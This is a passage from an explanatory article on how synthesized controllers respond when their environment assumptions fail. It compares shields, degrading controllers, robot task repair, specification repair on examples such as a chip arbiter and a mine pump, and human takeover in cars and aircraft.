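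The shield corrects an output immediately, but it has to be computed beforehand, which took 0.52 seconds for a map with 8 waypoints and one rule, and 690 seconds for one with 15 waypoints and two rules. In the worst case, computation time grows exponentially with the number of states needed to describe the rules. None of the reported shields for the 15-waypoint map enforced all six rules at once.

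These shields enforce only safety rules, so they don't ensure that the drone completes its mission. They also depend on the map, so if someone puts up a crane between two waypoints, they will still allow the drone to fly there.

### Controllers that degrade in proportion

Designers can also prepare for violated assumptions when they synthesize the main controller. An ordinary specification gives the controller no reason to keep its guarantees once an assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues call the remedy "Don't be Lazy!" They change the scores so that keeping the guarantee is worth 2 whether or not the assumption holds, while breaking it after the assumption is violated is worth only 1.

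Some methods preserve the full guarantee through a limited number of violations. A *k*-resilient controller tolerates up to *k* violations at a time, provided that the periods without violations are long enough for it to recover. When tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the synthesis program can show the designer the available trade-offs.

A controller that can't keep every guarantee can at least limit the damage. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a controller must grant two kinds of request immediately, but never both at once. It assumes the two never arrive together. If they do, an ordinary controller may ignore all requests from then on. A robust controller grants one, ignores the other and then continues normally.

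For safety rules, a simple measure of robustness is the number of time steps when the controller breaks a guarantee for each step when the environment breaks an assumption. The robust controller has a ratio of 1, so three double requests in 1,000 steps cause it to break a guarantee in at most three steps. Such a controller responds without delay because the response is already part of its program.

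The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a small failure, since a late reply and a collision may each last one time step. Designers can give each rule its own penalty, but they have to choose the penalties in advance. Bloem and colleagues also point out that robust methods optimise only the worst case. The resulting controller may do less than it could when the environment is more cooperative.

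### A robot that repairs its own task

The responses described so far leave the specification as it was. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, change it during operation. Their robot carries a cup between two tables, depending on whether the cup is full or empty. It assumes that certain obstacles never move and that the cup fills or empties only on the tables. The recovery has four steps:

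1. A monitor compares the state before each action with the state afterwards. If the change violates an assumption, the robot stops its current action.
2. The program relaxes the assumption just enough to allow the observed change, then tries to synthesize a new controller that starts from the robot's current state.
3. If no controller exists, the program searches for new skills, such as a different route. It does this by randomly altering the starting and end points of existing skills until the task becomes achievable.
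4. A motion planner turns the new skills into movements. If it can't, the search continues without those skills. If the search finds nothing, the program stops and reports to the user.

An older method that Meng and Kress-Gazit describe would ask the user for help at step 3. The user might add the assumption that an obstacle will eventually move out of the way, and the robot would wait. The new method looks for a way around the obstacle instead.

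The researchers caused three violations in one run with a real robot. The table shows the computing time in seconds:

| What happened | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Synthesizing a controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was going to put a block | 0.4 | 16 | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
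| A cone appeared in the robot's path | 0.5 | 95 | 2.6 | 98.1 |

The robot recovered each time. In the second case, it took the empty cup back to the loading table and waited for someone to fill it. But even the fastest repair took longer than most drivers need to take over, and a car at 108 km/h would travel 375 metres during that repair. The method therefore suits a robot that can stand still while the program runs.

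Detection was also easy in this test because a motion-capture system tracked the robot and all the objects, and someone entered the state of the cup on a keyboard. With ordinary cameras, the monitor could mistake a sensor error for a real change and relax an assumption that still held.

The program allows only the exact change it has seen, so a slightly different one can trigger another repair. For example, if the same stone moves while the cup is somewhere else, that counts as a new violation. Such narrow repairs keep the specification close to the original, but they could cause many interruptions in a busy workshop.

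New skills cannot repair some violations. If an obstacle enters the region where the robot already is, the robot has broken its safety rule, and no new skill can undo that. New skills also don't help if the robot's motors or position estimates are too unreliable for it to carry them out.

Searching for new skills becomes impractical when the robot's task has many possible states. *INPROVF*, the follow-up to this work, therefore uses a language model to propose the skills. A synthesis program then checks whether they make the task achievable. If they don't, the program returns an explanation in ordinary language of what would go wrong, and the model tries again. *INPROVF* demonstrates the method on 12 violations. A bad suggestion adds time but doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, since the robot uses only skills that pass the check.

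### Keeping every guarantee of the arbiter

Some systems cannot be given new skills. An arbiter on a chip, for example, can only grant or refuse access to a data line. For this example, Georgescu and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest change to the specification that makes a controller possible again.

The arbiter assumes that nobody ever locks the line, and one of its four guarantees bans access while the line is locked. Suppose someone locks it for one time step. Deleting only the assumption doesn't work, because the line could then stay locked forever and no controller could grant any requests. The simple repair is to delete a guarantee as well, in this case the ban on access while the line is locked, but the new controller would then ignore the lock.

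Georgescu and colleagues' program weakens assumptions instead of deleting them. It can limit an assumption to certain situations, add an exception, or replace "always" with "eventually" or "again and again". For the arbiter, it replaced the original assumption with two weaker ones, where *a* means that the line is unlocked:

- GF a: the line is unlocked again and again.
- G(a ∨ idle): whenever the line is locked, neither device is requesting or using it.

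All four guarantees still hold. If a locked line delays a request, the controller can grant it later because the line will be unlocked again.

The first assumption alone would have been enough. The program adds the second because Georgescu and colleagues prefer the strongest assumptions that fit the observations, whereas most researchers prefer the weakest. They argue that one observation is little evidence about how the environment behaves. A program that weakens an assumption too far in one direction may have to weaken it in another direction after the next violation, and the two changes together may force it to give up a guarantee.

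But this caution can lead to more repairs. If someone locks the line during a request, the second assumption fails and the program has to start another repair, even though the first assumption would have covered the event. Stronger assumptions therefore make more sense if repairs are quick.

The repair also affects monitoring, because a monitor can detect a locked line immediately but no monitor can detect a failure of GF a, which is a liveness property. If the line stays locked for an hour, a device may wait the whole hour without any violation of the specification. A designer who wants to call a person in that case would have to add a deadline.

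### The cost and the mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on five small specifications. The table shows how many true-or-false variables each one had and how many changed specifications the program examined:

| Case | Variables | Candidates with no possible controller | Candidates with a possible controller | Original guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 7 | 0 | 21 | All kept |
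| One traffic light | 4 | 9 | 3 | All kept |
| Two traffic lights | 5 | 0 | 21 | All kept |
| Arbiter | 5 | 285 | 546 | All kept |
| Mine pump | 3 | 809 | 3,762 | Methane rule weakened |

In every case, the program produced one final repair, which ranked above the results of simply deleting rules. The ranking uses the researchers' own logical criteria, so it doesn't show that engineers would prefer these repairs. The paper reports no computing times, but it describes the search as too slow to run during operation. Engineers would therefore have to predict violations and prepare the repairs in advance, so the method would help much less with events that nobody foresaw.

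A violated assumption causes a more serious problem in the mine pump example. The pump must run in the step after high water and stay off in the step after methane, because pumping in methane could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the controller can't obey both rules in the next step.

Georgescu and colleagues write that the controller must keep the methane rule, and suggest relaxing the water rule when methane is present. But their program's final repair keeps the water rule in full and weakens the methane rule, allowing the pump to run in the step after methane if high water and methane are both present in that step. The paper's results table nevertheless lists the guarantees as unchanged.

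The repaired specification also seems to contain a loophole like that of the coach who injures a player. Its new assumption is that high water and methane never occur together *while the pump is running*. If both appear and the controller immediately starts the pump, the controller violates this assumption and no longer has to meet its guarantees. If it leaves the pump off and either hazard then disappears, the two rules contradict each other. The only winning strategy therefore seems to be to run the pump when both hazards are present, which is when running it is most dangerous.

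A logical ranking can't show that an explosion is worse than a flood. Georgescu and colleagues accept this and recommend that a person choose when logic can't rank two sets of guarantees. For the mine pump, however, they present it as an advantage that the program found only one repair, so nobody had to choose. An engineer should probably review every repair that affects a safety rule before a machine uses it.

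RepairRL, which Georgescu and colleagues presented in 2025, does make repairs during operation. It combines a shield with a learning agent, which can pursue other aims, such as pumping when electricity is cheap, as long as the shield allows it. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent, repairs the specification and computes a new shield. In tests with the mine pump and the video game Seaquest, the agent stayed close to the best possible reward and fully obeyed the logical rules. In the mine, those rules must have been weakened, because no controller can satisfy both original rules after high water and methane coincide. The pause also has to be safe, and the mine can keep flooding while the system computes a new shield.

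### Comparison with human takeover

| Response | Time needed | Needed in advance | Guarantee after the violation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | 2.72 seconds on average for drivers, with some much slower | Assumptions to monitor, a value for T and an available operator | Automatic controller avoids failure for up to T − 1 steps; none for the operator's actions | Operator responds late or wrongly |
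| Backup controller | One check, such as 0.1 seconds | A verified backup and the region where it works | Safety, but not the task | The violation also affects the backup |
| Shield | None | Safety rules and a correct model | The safety rules, but not the task | The model is wrong, or corrections continue indefinitely |
| Degrading controller | None | A measure of how serious each failure is | A limit on failures relative to violations | A failure that counts as small does serious harm |
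| Robot recovery | 12.5 to 98 seconds in one test | A formal task, a motion planner and a safe way to wait | The full task under relaxed assumptions, if a repair exists | No repair exists, or the robot can't wait |
| Learned specification | Not reported; too slow during operation | Predictions of likely violations | All or some of the original guarantees | The program gives up the wrong guarantee |

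The strongest reason to call a person is that every automatic response in the table depends on a model that someone wrote beforehand. A person can notice something the model leaves out. They can pick up the cone, phone the person who locked the line, or decide that flooding a mine is better than risking an explosion. They can also abandon the task, an option that a repair program has only if its designer included it.

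But this flexibility helps only if the person has time to understand the situation. Many drivers need several seconds just to start steering. The Air France 447 crew had more time but still misunderstood what was happening. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up when hundreds of vehicles needed help at once. A backup controller or a shield would have responded equally quickly in every vehicle.

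Automatic responses also depend on assumptions, which can fail across a whole fleet at once. If every car's backup assumes a dry road, rain affects them all. Engineers could monitor the backup's assumptions and add a second backup, but that would also have assumptions. At some point they have to accept the remaining risk or rely on a person.

The choice between an automatic response and human takeover depends mainly on how quickly the danger develops and whether a simple action is reliably safe. Automatic braking suits an obstacle directly ahead, because there is little time and the right action is usually clear. A stationary robot with a blocked route can wait for a person, who may find a solution that its program would not. Neither approach works well for a sudden, unforeseen danger with no simple safe response.

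### An automatic backup while the person is called

Designers can combine responses. In the obstacle example, the car could ask the driver to take over at 200 metres and let the backup brake at 79 metres if the driver has not responded. At 108 km/h, this gives the driver about 4 seconds. A driver who responds in time can change lanes and continue the trip. Otherwise, the car stops. The regulated stopping manoeuvres for automated cars follow the same order.

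The 2014 design could work this way if its procedure measured the distance to states from which the backup can no longer keep the machine safe, rather than to states in which the controller is about to fail. The alarm would then come at least T steps before the last moment the backup could act. This change would also settle what happens when *auto* is false and nobody has responded. The automatic controller would drive during the warning period, and the backup would take over at the end of it.

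Other combinations give the person a different role. Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot tries to repair the task first and contacts the user only if that fails. This reduces interruptions, but the user may hear about the problem a minute or more after it began. In Humphrey and colleagues' design, the operator sets the drone's goals throughout the flight while the shield enforces the safety rules, so the operator stays involved and there is no sudden takeover.

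On Air France 447, a simple temporary backup that held the aircraft's nose angle and engine power steady might have given the crew time to find the right procedure. It would not have needed the faulty airspeed readings, but it would also have had to work without anything else that the ice had disabled.

A combined design is safer only to the extent that the person and the backup fail for different reasons. Suppose that drivers miss 10% of takeover requests and the backup fails in 2% of cases. If these failures are independent, both occur in only 0.2% of cases. But on a wet road, a driver who responds late uses the same brakes as the backup, with the same poor grip. Drivers may also respond less often once they learn that the car will stop by itself.

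The designer must also decide whether the backup stays active after the person takes over. An active backup can prevent a hasty mistake, such as steering into another car, but it can also block the right action if the person has seen something that the backup's model leaves out. Switching it off avoids blocking the person, but removes the protection when the person knows least about the situation. One compromise is to keep the backup active for a few seconds after the takeover and let the person override it with a firm, deliberate input.
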